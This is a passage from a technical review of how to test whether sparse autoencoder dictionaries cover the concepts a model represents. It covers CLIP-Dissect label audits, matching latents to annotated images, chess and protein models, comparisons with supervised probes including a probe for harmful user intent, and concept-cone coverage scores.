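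Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the accuracy of CLIP-Dissect and expect it to improve with better vision-language models. A better model would fix some of the confusion between zebras and stripes, but it would not help with "canine", since each latent would still get only one name.

This audit is also partly circular, because CLIP is both the model under study and the model used to name the latents. If CLIP's text network does not connect the phrase "made of pores" with pictures of porous things, the right latent is unlikely to get that label, even if the image network has a clear direction for porous surfaces.

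### Weak matches that count as coverage

CLIP-Dissect's last step always returns a concept, even when all the scores are low. Kulkarni and colleagues don't mention a minimum score, and the public *CLIP-Dissect* code doesn't apply one in its scoring function. The audit may have used its own cutoff, but this could not be checked in their code repository, which in May 2026 held only a notice that the code would be available soon.

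It is hard to say exactly how many labels are weak. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge whether the labels of 500 neurons matched the ten images that activated each neuron most. Counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average was 0.655. Neurons with a soft-WPMI score above 0.16 averaged 0.75 and the others about 0.53, so Oikarinen and Weng suggest 0.16 as a cutoff for calling a neuron interpretable. In a larger study with paid online raters, the tool's labels averaged 3.57 out of 5 for agreement. Labels drawn at random from the word list still averaged 2.61, so raters are fairly forgiving of bad labels.

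The audited SAE's average score is 0.154, just below that cutoff. This comparison is rough because Oikarinen and Weng set the cutoff on neurons from different networks, and the score also depends on the model used for naming. When Kulkarni and colleagues used other CLIP-like models, the same SAE's average rose to as much as 0.220. The scores behind the 0.154 average also vary widely. The 30,000 latents they kept average 0.238, while the 35,536 they discarded average 0.084, and the coverage counts include labels from both groups.

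Counting only the latents that were kept lowers coverage of the concept list from 72.8% to an estimated 54%. This assumes that exactly 30,000 of the repaired SAE's 32,169 units are original latents. The other 2,169 would then be VLG-CBM concepts that no kept latent had as its label, which leaves 2,560 concepts covered. The drop doesn't measure label quality alone, because latents also had to score well on steering to be kept.

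Sparse latents cause a further problem. The public code always takes the top 100 images for each latent, so when a latent fires on fewer, the rest are images that don't activate it. For image networks of CLIP's type, the code uses one activation per image. With 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, and 20 active latents on each, the 65,536 latents would fire a million times in total, or about 15 times each. A typical label would then rest mostly on images that don't activate the latent. If the audit instead combined activations from all parts of each image, the problem would be much smaller.

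### What chance would produce

If each of the 65,536 latents were labeled at random from a list of M equally likely concepts, a given concept would go unused with probability (1 − 1/M)^65,536. For the list of 20,000 words this is about 3.8%, so random labels would cover about 96.2% of the list. They would cover more than 99.9% of each of the other four lists.

The trained SAE scored lower than this on all five lists, including Broden. Meaningless labels would do better, so a high count on this test is poor evidence that an SAE represents the concepts.

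An untrained SAE would make a fairer comparison, but Kulkarni and colleagues report no coverage count for one. Its labels would be unevenly spread because some words suit mixed collections of photographs better than others, so its coverage could be well below the random figure. Without that count, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% coverage on the VLG-CBM list is due to training. This baseline matters because Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that untrained SAEs also match some concepts and that their scores rise with dictionary size.

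### Words for things nobody can see

The lists of common words include words such as "although" and "because", which no photograph shows. An image SAE doesn't need a latent for "although", but lacking one lowers its coverage as much as lacking one for "bicycle". The 28.0% on the long list is therefore the least informative of the five results.

Such words can also raise coverage. CLIP can score every word on the list against every image, so an abstract word can get the highest score on a latent with no clear pattern. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that their tool labelled "music", which seemed wrong to them. Human annotators could not find a clear concept for that neuron either.

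### What the audit supports

The counts do show that a user who searched the labels of the 65,536 latents for each VLG-CBM phrase would fail to find 1,284 of the phrases, more than a quarter. Vivek Narayanaswamy, one of the researchers, makes a claim of similar strength in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory article, where he says of an SAE that "the concepts it extracts might not be complete or directly relevant".

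The labels are also concentrated. An average of 19 latents share each label in use, whereas evenly spread labels would have reached nearly every VLG-CBM concept. Many latents may have learned variants of the same common things, as the theory of splitting predicts, or the naming method may favour certain phrases. Checking whether latents with the same label fire on the same images could help separate these explanations.

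The counts do not show that 27–45% of the concepts are missing in the strict sense. Kulkarni and colleagues did not train probes on the unused concepts, so CLIP's layer 22 may not represent some of them at all. They also did not check whether a latent with another name, or several latents together, would pick them out.

### Starting from the concept

Much of the trouble arises because the audit finds the best concept for each latent, while a user wants the best latent for each concept. Those matches can be found by reading down the columns of the same score table. In the small example, the best score for "canine" is 0.38 and for "stripes" 0.25, so both pass a minimum of 0.16, while "justice" fails with 0.05. "Zebra" still passes wrongly, because CLIP's error is in the scores. The public code already computes a score for every pair of latent and concept, so this version of the audit would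 take almost no extra computation. It would still need an untrained SAE for comparison, since the best of 65,536 scores can be high by chance.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) also starts from the concept, but uses labelled images in place of CLIP. It tests 1,808 categories from six collections, including objects, scenes, foods, textures and facial emotions. For each category, it uses 50 training images to select the one or five dictionary entries that best separate the category from the rest. It then measures, on separate images, how well those entries rank members of the category above everything else. Near-synonyms cannot displace each other, because the same entry can be selected for any number of categories. However, the test needs labelled examples of every concept, which few users have for phrases like "white wing tips".

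CLIP-Dissect works only with images, so an audit of a language model's SAE would need a different naming tool. The usual substitute is to have another language model write each label in its own words. Someone then has to decide whether a latent labeled "mocking praise" covers "sarcasm", a decision CLIP-Dissect avoids by choosing labels from a fixed list. A strict rule and a lenient one could give very different coverage percentages for the same SAE.

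## Tests against annotated data and models with known contents

Annotated data allows a stronger check than counting labels. People mark which photographs, sentences or proteins have each concept, and the tester looks for a latent, or a small group of latents, that fires on the marked inputs and on few others.

### Scoring a match

Suppose 10 of 100 bird photographs show a striped belly. A latent's precision is the share of the photographs it fires on that really show one. Its recall is the share of the ten striped bellies that it fires on. F1 combines the two:

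F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The numbers below are invented, and latents A and B never fire on the same photograph.

| Latent fires on | Photographs | Striped bellies among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: striped bellies seen from the front | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B: striped bellies seen from the side | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C: stripes anywhere on the bird | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
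| A or B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Someone who tests one latent at a time would pick C, which is wrong almost half the time it fires. A and B each miss at least half of the striped bellies, but together they detect nine of the ten with one false positive.

### Matching groups of latents to annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues built a test of this kind from two collections of photographs. CUB contains photographs of birds, annotated with 312 attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, annotated with 80 kinds of object. The researchers turned each image into a single vector, once with CLIP and once with DINOv2, another image model. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on these vectors.

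They compared four types of SAE, including the TopK and Matryoshka types mentioned earlier. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of images, so some images can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. All types except JumpReLU had a limit of 32 active latents per image, to match the average number of attributes in CUB.

With 4,096 latents there are about 11 billion possible groups of three, too many to try for every attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore build each group greedily, treating a latent as on whenever its value is above zero:

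1. List all the images that have the attribute.
2. Score every latent against the images still on the list, and take the best one.
3. Add it to the group, which counts as on whenever at least one of its latents is on. If this does not raise the group's F1 on the full annotations, leave the latent out and stop.
4. Otherwise, cross off the images the new latent fires on and return to step 2, until the group reaches its maximum size. The default maximum is three.

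The score in step 2 can be F1, but a version that gives more weight to precision usually works better:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5

Precision matters more at this stage because a later latent can catch examples that earlier ones missed but cannot remove their false positives. In the bird example, F1 would choose C first. C fires on every striped belly, leaving none for another latent to catch, so the group's F1 would stay at 0.71. With β = 0.5, the scores are 0.77 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.61 for C, so the procedure picks A first. On the six remaining striped bellies, B scores 0.83 and C scores 0.38, so it adds B. Adding C would lower the group's F1 to about 0.7, so the procedure stops with A and B, at an F1 of 0.90.

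The "at least one" rule can miss attributes that combine two concepts. Klotz and colleagues motivate groups with the example of one latent for stripes and another for bellies, but their rule cannot use that pair to detect striped bellies, because the group would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. The pair detects a striped belly only if both latents must be on, which is how Zhang and colleagues define a group. An attribute that fails under one rule may pass under the other, so a careful search should try both.

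The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. It is computed on the same annotations used to choose the latents, so part of it is due to chance, especially in large dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets under the same procedure. They also tested whether commonly used scores distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. A measure by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, based on the similarity of the images that activate a latent, barely did.

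After the subtraction, groups matched the annotations better than single latents for all four types of SAE. Selecting the groups greedily worked better than taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, the top ten scored 0.08 in an SAE with 256 latents and 0.16 in one with 2,048, while greedy groups of up to ten scored 0.34 and 0.40. In a separate run on CUB that allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the attributes needed no more than five. A few needed more than ten, and Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE has not properly learned those.

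Every SAE still scored well below supervised probes trained on the same image vectors. The vectors therefore contain much attribute information that this method cannot find in any small group of latents. Some failures fit the theory that training neglects rare concepts. For example, very few CUB photographs show purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to that attribute showed them.

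### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match the annotations for the wrong reason. In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Such a latent scores well because balls and tennis courts often appear together.

To expose cases like this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They used an image-editing model to change a single feature of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or to remove one kind of object from a COCO scene. People checked all the retained COCO pairs and the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. The final set has 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

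Let g be 1 if at least one latent in a group is on, and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the researchers compute

δ_add = g_add(after) − g_add(before)

δ_rem = g_rem(after) − g_rem(before)

where g_add is for the group matched to the attribute that the edit adds and g_rem is for the group matched to the one it removes. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

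If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off in every pair, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. The COCO edits only remove objects, so the first term is zero and the maximum score is 1. Untrained SAEs score close to zero.

Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the matching score rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, TAPAScores for TopK and BatchTopK also declined in the larger dictionaries, although matching scores did not. A plausible reason is that a larger dictionary has more latents for things that merely accompany an attribute.

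The pattern has exceptions. Matryoshka SAEs on COCO responded best with 2,048 latents, and with DINOv2 their response on birds was best at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to large SAEs trained on far more data. They trained each SAE on a single image collection, and on CUB the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose with dictionary size, which suggests that the larger ones had too little data. Their largest dictionary is also one-sixteenth the size of the one Kulkarni and colleagues audited.

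The edits also switched groups of latents on or off when those groups were matched to attributes the edits were not meant to change. This happened in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for someone who relies on a particular latent. Flawed edits may explain part of the rate on birds, since reviewers rejected about a tenth of a sample of bird pairs that the classifier had not flagged.

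The engineer looking for sarcasm could run the same kind of test on text by rewriting a few dozen sarcastic messages as sincere ones, keeping the complaint unchanged, and checking whether the matched latents switch off. If they stay on, they probably track complaints.

### Board games as a known concept set

Board games avoid annotation errors because a program can work out the exact position from the list of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only moves, but linear probes can read the board from their activations almost perfectly. The researchers therefore had a list of concepts they knew the models represented, with 768 for chess, of the form "white knight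 on f3", and 128 for Othello.

They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, and scored them in two ways. Their coverage measure takes the best single latent for each concept:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max F1(latent i at threshold t, concept g)

G is the concept set, and the maximum runs over latents and thresholds. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its highest value. Coverage is an average F1, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the SAE represents 48% of the concepts.

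Board reconstruction can use many latents. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that indicates a concept with at least 0.95 precision. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a concept is present whenever any of its latents is on, and compute F1 for the whole board. The table shows the best scores.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
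|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained game model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a game model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe on the trained game model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike the baseline of Klotz and colleagues, this one uses a trained SAE and a game model with random weights, so its score reflects what an SAE can pick up from the text of the moves alone.

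Most of the board can be recovered from many of the chess SAEs' latents together, but much of it seems to be missing when latents are judged one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a latent fires, there is almost always a knight on f3, but it doesn't fire when the knight is there without the pawn. An appendix lists lower scores for the same chess concepts, 0.41 for single latents and 0.67 for many together, but the gap is still large.

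The Othello coverage figure probably understates what single latents can do. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the test in *From States to Dynamics* and noted that its Othello score is an average over 192 concepts, of which only 128 can score above zero because the test ignores empty squares. The highest possible average is therefore 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the original ones. If the original 0.52 has the same ceiling, the average over the 128 concepts is 0.78.

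Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for chess strategy. In this selection, the last two columns give the F1 of the best single latent.

| Concept | Probe | SAE on trained model | SAE on random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
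| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The 0.96 for having a queen is only slightly above the random model's 0.93, which is probably high because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. "Can give check" comes closest to being missing in the strict sense. A probe detects it well, but the best latent hardly beats the random model, and combining high-precision latents gives only 0.27. The result for forks is less clear, because even the probe does poorly and the model may not represent forks linearly at all.

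An F1 score of about 0.5 can be very weak evidence that a latent matches a concept. If a property holds in 35% of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.52. Common concepts therefore need a higher score than rare ones for a match to be meaningful.

An SAE can score well through a shortcut even when the labels are perfect. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so much of the board can be predicted from the move number alone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore leave out pieces on their starting squares. When they included them, the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

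### Later tests with known contents

The board-game test was early work on small models, and others have since used it to choose between SAEs. For example, *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, kept the SAEs whose single latents best distinguished positions with each of 93 labelled chess concepts from positions without it.

The type of SAE can make a large difference. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the Othello model at similar levels of sparsity and got reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. But *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no clear difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four other types on the chess model. The paper suggests that the model's small size may be part of the reason.

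There is no complete list of the concepts in an ordinary language model to test SAEs against. *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures for SAEs trained on such models, therefore relies on indirect tests, such as how well a few latents can classify labelled text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, some of them nested, and records when each is active.

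*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used these artificial activations and SAEs for a real language model to check the measures in *SAEBench*. The most reliable measure was how well a probe can classify inputs from 113 labelled datasets using only a few latents, which supports testing against annotations. Even this measure could not reliably separate variants of the same type of SAE, so small differences in score mean little. Scores on two measures based on deleting latents sometimes got worse as the SAE trained.

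*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result like Plascencia's. Three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in activations built from 3,200 known directions, but recovered almost none of those directions. Results on artificial data are exact, but they apply only to activations that follow the researchers' assumptions.

### Protein models and a curated database

Biology has large annotated databases that researchers built for other purposes. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used one of them, Swiss-Prot, to test SAEs for a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each layer's SAE has 10,240 latents. The concepts were 433 annotations, such as binding sites and domains, which are functional regions of a protein.

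Recall per amino acid can understate how well a latent detects a domain, because a domain can be hundreds of amino acids long. One latent fires on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and never outside these domains, yet its recall per amino acid is 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the latent fires anywhere inside it, which raises the recall to 1. This measure suits a user who wants to know whether a protein contains the domain, but not one who needs to know where the domain begins and ends.

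Simon and Zou looked for matches on 25,000 proteins and checked them on another 25,000 to guard against chance matches. They required an F1 above 0.5 on both sets and found latents for up to 143 concepts, at most 33% of those tested, while neurons matched only 15. They report no probes for the other concepts, so the model may not represent some of them.

SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights had no latents for the biological concepts but hundreds for individual amino acids, which are the model's input symbols. A concept set full of such easy items would give almost any SAE a high score.

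The F1 cutoff of 0.5 is lenient. Three latents pass it for a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the highest-scoring one is specific to that family. The other two also fire on similar barrels in other proteins.

### Gaps in the annotations

A latent can be marked wrong because an annotation is missing or incorrect. One of Simon and Zou's latents fires on a short pattern called the Nudix box. It fired strongly on a protein that had no such annotation in Swiss-Prot, which the test counts as a false alarm, but another database records the pattern in that protein. Klotz and colleagues found similar errors in CUB, including a bird with a striped breast whose annotation was clearly wrong. It therefore helps to check some of a latent's false alarms before rejecting it for low precision.

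Annotations also cover only what someone has recorded. Fewer than 20% of the protein latents matched any Swiss-Prot concept, but many of the others may still track something consistent. A language model's descriptions of a sample of latents predicted their activity on new proteins fairly well, and almost equally well for latents with and without a Swiss-Prot match. If the concept a user needs is not in the annotations, these tests cannot show whether the SAE has it.

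People may also draw distinctions that the model does not. CUB separates orange upperparts from orange underparts, but three of the four images that most activated the latents matched to "orange upperparts" showed orange underparts. The SAE may have lost the distinction, or CLIP may never have made it, and a probe for that attribute would help tell which. Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The evidence for use is stronger in chess, where the model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the board. Most annotated concepts lack such evidence, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

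## Comparisons with supervised probes and concept directions

When no latent matches a set of annotations, either the model doesn't represent the concept or the SAE didn't isolate it in a single latent. A probe on the raw activations helps tell which. If the model does represent the concept, probes on the SAE's code and reconstruction can show whether the SAE lost it or spread it across many latents.

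### What can go wrong with a probe

A probe can score poorly on a concept the model represents because the labels are incomplete. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, trained probes on a protein structure prediction model to find the parts of a protein that form helices. Probes reached an F1 of 0.85 against labels covering every position, but only 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, the database Simon and Zou used, because it leaves most positions unlabelled. About 90% of the apparent false positives were helices.

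The model may also fail to recognise the examples in the test. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked the model whether each email was spam, kept only the emails it classified correctly, and then trained probes to detect spam. The engineer could filter sarcastic messages in the same way, so that if a probe fails, it isn't because the model misunderstood the messages.

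Extra negative examples can partly make up for having few positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured their probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. When they had ten or fewer spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. An engineer with only a few sarcastic messages should therefore train on all the sincere ones available.

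A probe can also score well without detecting the intended concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, includes a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and a probe on the raw activations had picked up the same cue. Probes can even learn arbitrary labels, as *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on control tasks. In a control task, researchers replace the real labels with meaningless ones and train the probe again. If it scores almost as well, the original score is poor evidence that the model represents the concept.

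Even a sound probe may read information that the model never uses. Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction that identified strands, another structural element of proteins, with an F1 of 0.78. Adding this direction to the activations did not produce more strands in the predicted structures, although directions for helices and unstructured coil did change the predictions. The researchers suspect that the model builds strands from a separate representation of pairs of positions, which their edit could not reach. An SAE that lacks such a direction is worse for detecting the concept, but may be no worse for controlling the model.

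### Latents against probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy and whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and took the layer 20 activation at the last token. They then trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

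For the SAE probes, they used public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. This ranking favours latents that take large values, so it can miss a latent with smaller values that separates the classes better. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that correcting for scale helps when a probe uses fewer than 32 latents, so the correction is worth making when searching for a single latent.

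Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

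SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The researchers tested these conditions because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should have less room to overfit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipped labels made the validation data unreliable for choosing a method, so in that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues suggest that lost information is a likely reason for the lack of improvement. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so it can discard information about a concept but cannot add any.

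A supervised probe can outperform SAE latents on a concept that the SAE covers, so these comparisons do not measure coverage. If a probe on raw activations has an AUC of 0.98 and a few latents reach 0.97, the SAE plainly represents the concept. For a user with a list of concepts, the size of the gap for each concept is more useful than which method wins on average.

The study's individual cases are more informative about missing concepts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test examples into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it does not fire on the French phrase. A user who tested only English data would have counted the concept as covered. SAE probes often handled such changes worse than logistic regression did. Removing seemingly irrelevant latents raised scores on two of the three tasks examined, but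 the gains were much smaller than the original drops.

Checking only the last token can miss a latent that fires earlier, as a sarcasm latent might on "Great, another delay" in the middle of a message. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe on raw activations that learns how much weight to give each token. The advantage therefore came largely from using the whole text, and a search for a missing concept should do the same.

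Wrong labels can also favour a probe over a latent. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text did considerably better than a raw probe trained on the original labels, probably because the probe had learned some of the labelling mistakes.

The 113 tasks have since become a benchmark for dictionaries, and *Beyond SAEs* also uses them. A high score on such tests may not depend on anything the SAE learned. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a dictionary taken directly from the matrix that turns a model's final activations into next-token scores achieved 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy on a similar test.

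### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to study one safety-relevant concept in depth, whether a user is asking for something harmful. Their training prompts included both harmful and ordinary requests. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some prompts that only looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a harmful passage contains.

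For a harder test, they assembled 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were absent from the training data. SAE probes did not do well on these prompts. This was unexpected, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents had seemed less likely to rely on accidental features of the training set.

| Probe on | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
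|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse; does not fit even the training set | Below the raw probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the raw probe |
| The SAE's reconstruction x̂ | 0.002 below the raw probe | 0.048 below the raw probe |

Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the raw probe.

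Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form. Some directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe must approximate them with other latents. Or the dictionary may represent accidental features of the training data just as well as the relevant ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to select the relevant ones. They guess that several of these explanations are true.

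The last row of the table is for a probe on the reconstruction. This probe can use every active latent, so its lower score cannot come from using too few of them. On familiar prompts it scores almost as well as the raw probe, so most of the gap between the single latent and the raw probe there is due to scattering. A test on familiar prompts alone would not have shown the loss on unfamiliar prompts, where the reconstruction lacks something that the raw activations still contain, as one would expect if directions were missing.

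Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to clean the data before the comparison. A latent that detects question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Fixing such differences also helped the raw probe, which might otherwise have learned them. The researchers had originally reasoned that an ideal SAE should generalise better than a raw probe, but they are no longer sure. They still concluded that current SAEs do not isolate the concepts needed for this task, and their team gave SAE research a lower priority.

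### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

A probe measures how well a concept can be read from a model's activations, but an SAE is also meant to reconstruct those activations and allow precise edits to them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested all three abilities by comparing SAEs with a supervised dictionary built for one task.

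The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had identified which parts of the small language model GPT-2 small solve it. Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. They then approximate the activation for a prompt as

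a ≈ ā + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts. The vector u for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus ā. This works because the three attributes vary independently in the prompts. For attributes that tend to occur together, the researchers recommend fitting the vectors by regression.

To change Mary to another name, the method subtracts Mary's vector and adds the other name's. More than 80% of the time, the model's answer after this edit matched the answer it gives when its activations come from a prompt that contains the other name. A working dictionary with one entry per attribute value therefore exists, which makes it a fair benchmark for this task.

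SAEs did less well. Editing two, four or six latents in SAEs trained on prompts of this type could switch the order of the names, but had only a small effect on the next name. In SAEs trained on ordinary web text, a noticeable effect often required editing 32 or more latents. These SAEs performed about as well as a control SAE trained on the task's prompts with its decoder directions kept random. Yet many of their latents could be clearly interpreted in terms of the names and their order, so a sensible label did not guarantee that editing a latent would control the attribute.

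The study also contains one of the clearest cases of an SAE leaving out something the model uses. At one point in the network, the activations represent both the next name and the repeated name, and removing either one affects the answer by a similar amount. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned latents for many of the next names but few of the repeated ones. Rarity can't easily explain this, since every prompt contains both. But the vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the vectors for the next names, the SAEs learned steadily more latents for repeated names. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a latent for a weaker concept reduces the loss less.

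At the same point, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. The dictionaries thus used latents for fragments of one attribute while lacking latents for another.

Makelov and colleagues studied one task in one small model, and they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Humans also chose the three attributes, and a different description of the prompts might fit the model equally well. To limit this problem, their editing test allows edits with any SAE latents that work, whatever those latents mean. For most concepts on a user's list, nobody knows enough about how the model works to build such a benchmark.

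### Rebuilding supervised directions from the dictionary

A less demanding comparison needs only a supervised direction for each concept. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and colleagues take these directions from a concept bottleneck and try to rebuild each one from the SAE's decoder directions. Latents are never negative, so an SAE can add its decoder directions but not subtract them. The vectors it can build this way form a cone.

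Let v_i be the supervised direction for concept i, and d_j the decoder direction of latent j. The test looks for non-negative weights α_ij that minimise

‖v_i − Σ_j α_ij d_j‖² + λ Σ_j α_ij

The second term favours solutions that use few latents, as the L1 penalty does in SAE training. With the best weights for every concept, the score is

coverage = Σ_i ‖Σ_j α_ij d_j‖² / Σ_i ‖v_i‖²

This is the squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. It equals 1 if the dictionary can rebuild every concept direction exactly.

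Without its sarcasm latent, the toy SAE from the first section has only the directions (1, 0) for praise and (0, 1) for complaint. We ignore the penalty here. A supervised sarcasm direction of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so coverage is 1 even though no latent tracks sarcasm. A concept pointing along (−0.6, 0.8) would need a negative amount of praise. The best available sum is (0, 0.8), so coverage is 0.64.

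Rocchi and colleagues compared trained SAEs with untrained ones, whose directions were random, on several image networks, including ResNet-50. For ImageNet, their reference set had 3,545 concepts from the concept bottleneck model VLG-CBM, which was also the source of one of the lists in the audit by Kulkarni and colleagues. For the bird photographs in CUB, it had 168 attributes. They also fitted a linear model to predict the bottleneck's concept activations from all the SAE's latents. Its R² is the share of the variation in those activations that it explains.

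| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | R², trained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Training greatly lowers an SAE's coverage, because random directions are spread over the whole space. The ResNet-50 activations have 2,048 dimensions and the SAE has 4,096 latents, twice as many. By Wendel's theorem, if exactly twice as many directions as dimensions are drawn at random, with no preference for any direction over its opposite, there is an even chance that their non-negative sums can reach every vector in the space. Such a dictionary could rebuild any direction, including meaningless ones, and only the penalty would keep its coverage below 1. Training pulls the directions towards patterns in the data, which narrows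 the cone of vectors that their non-negative sums can reach.

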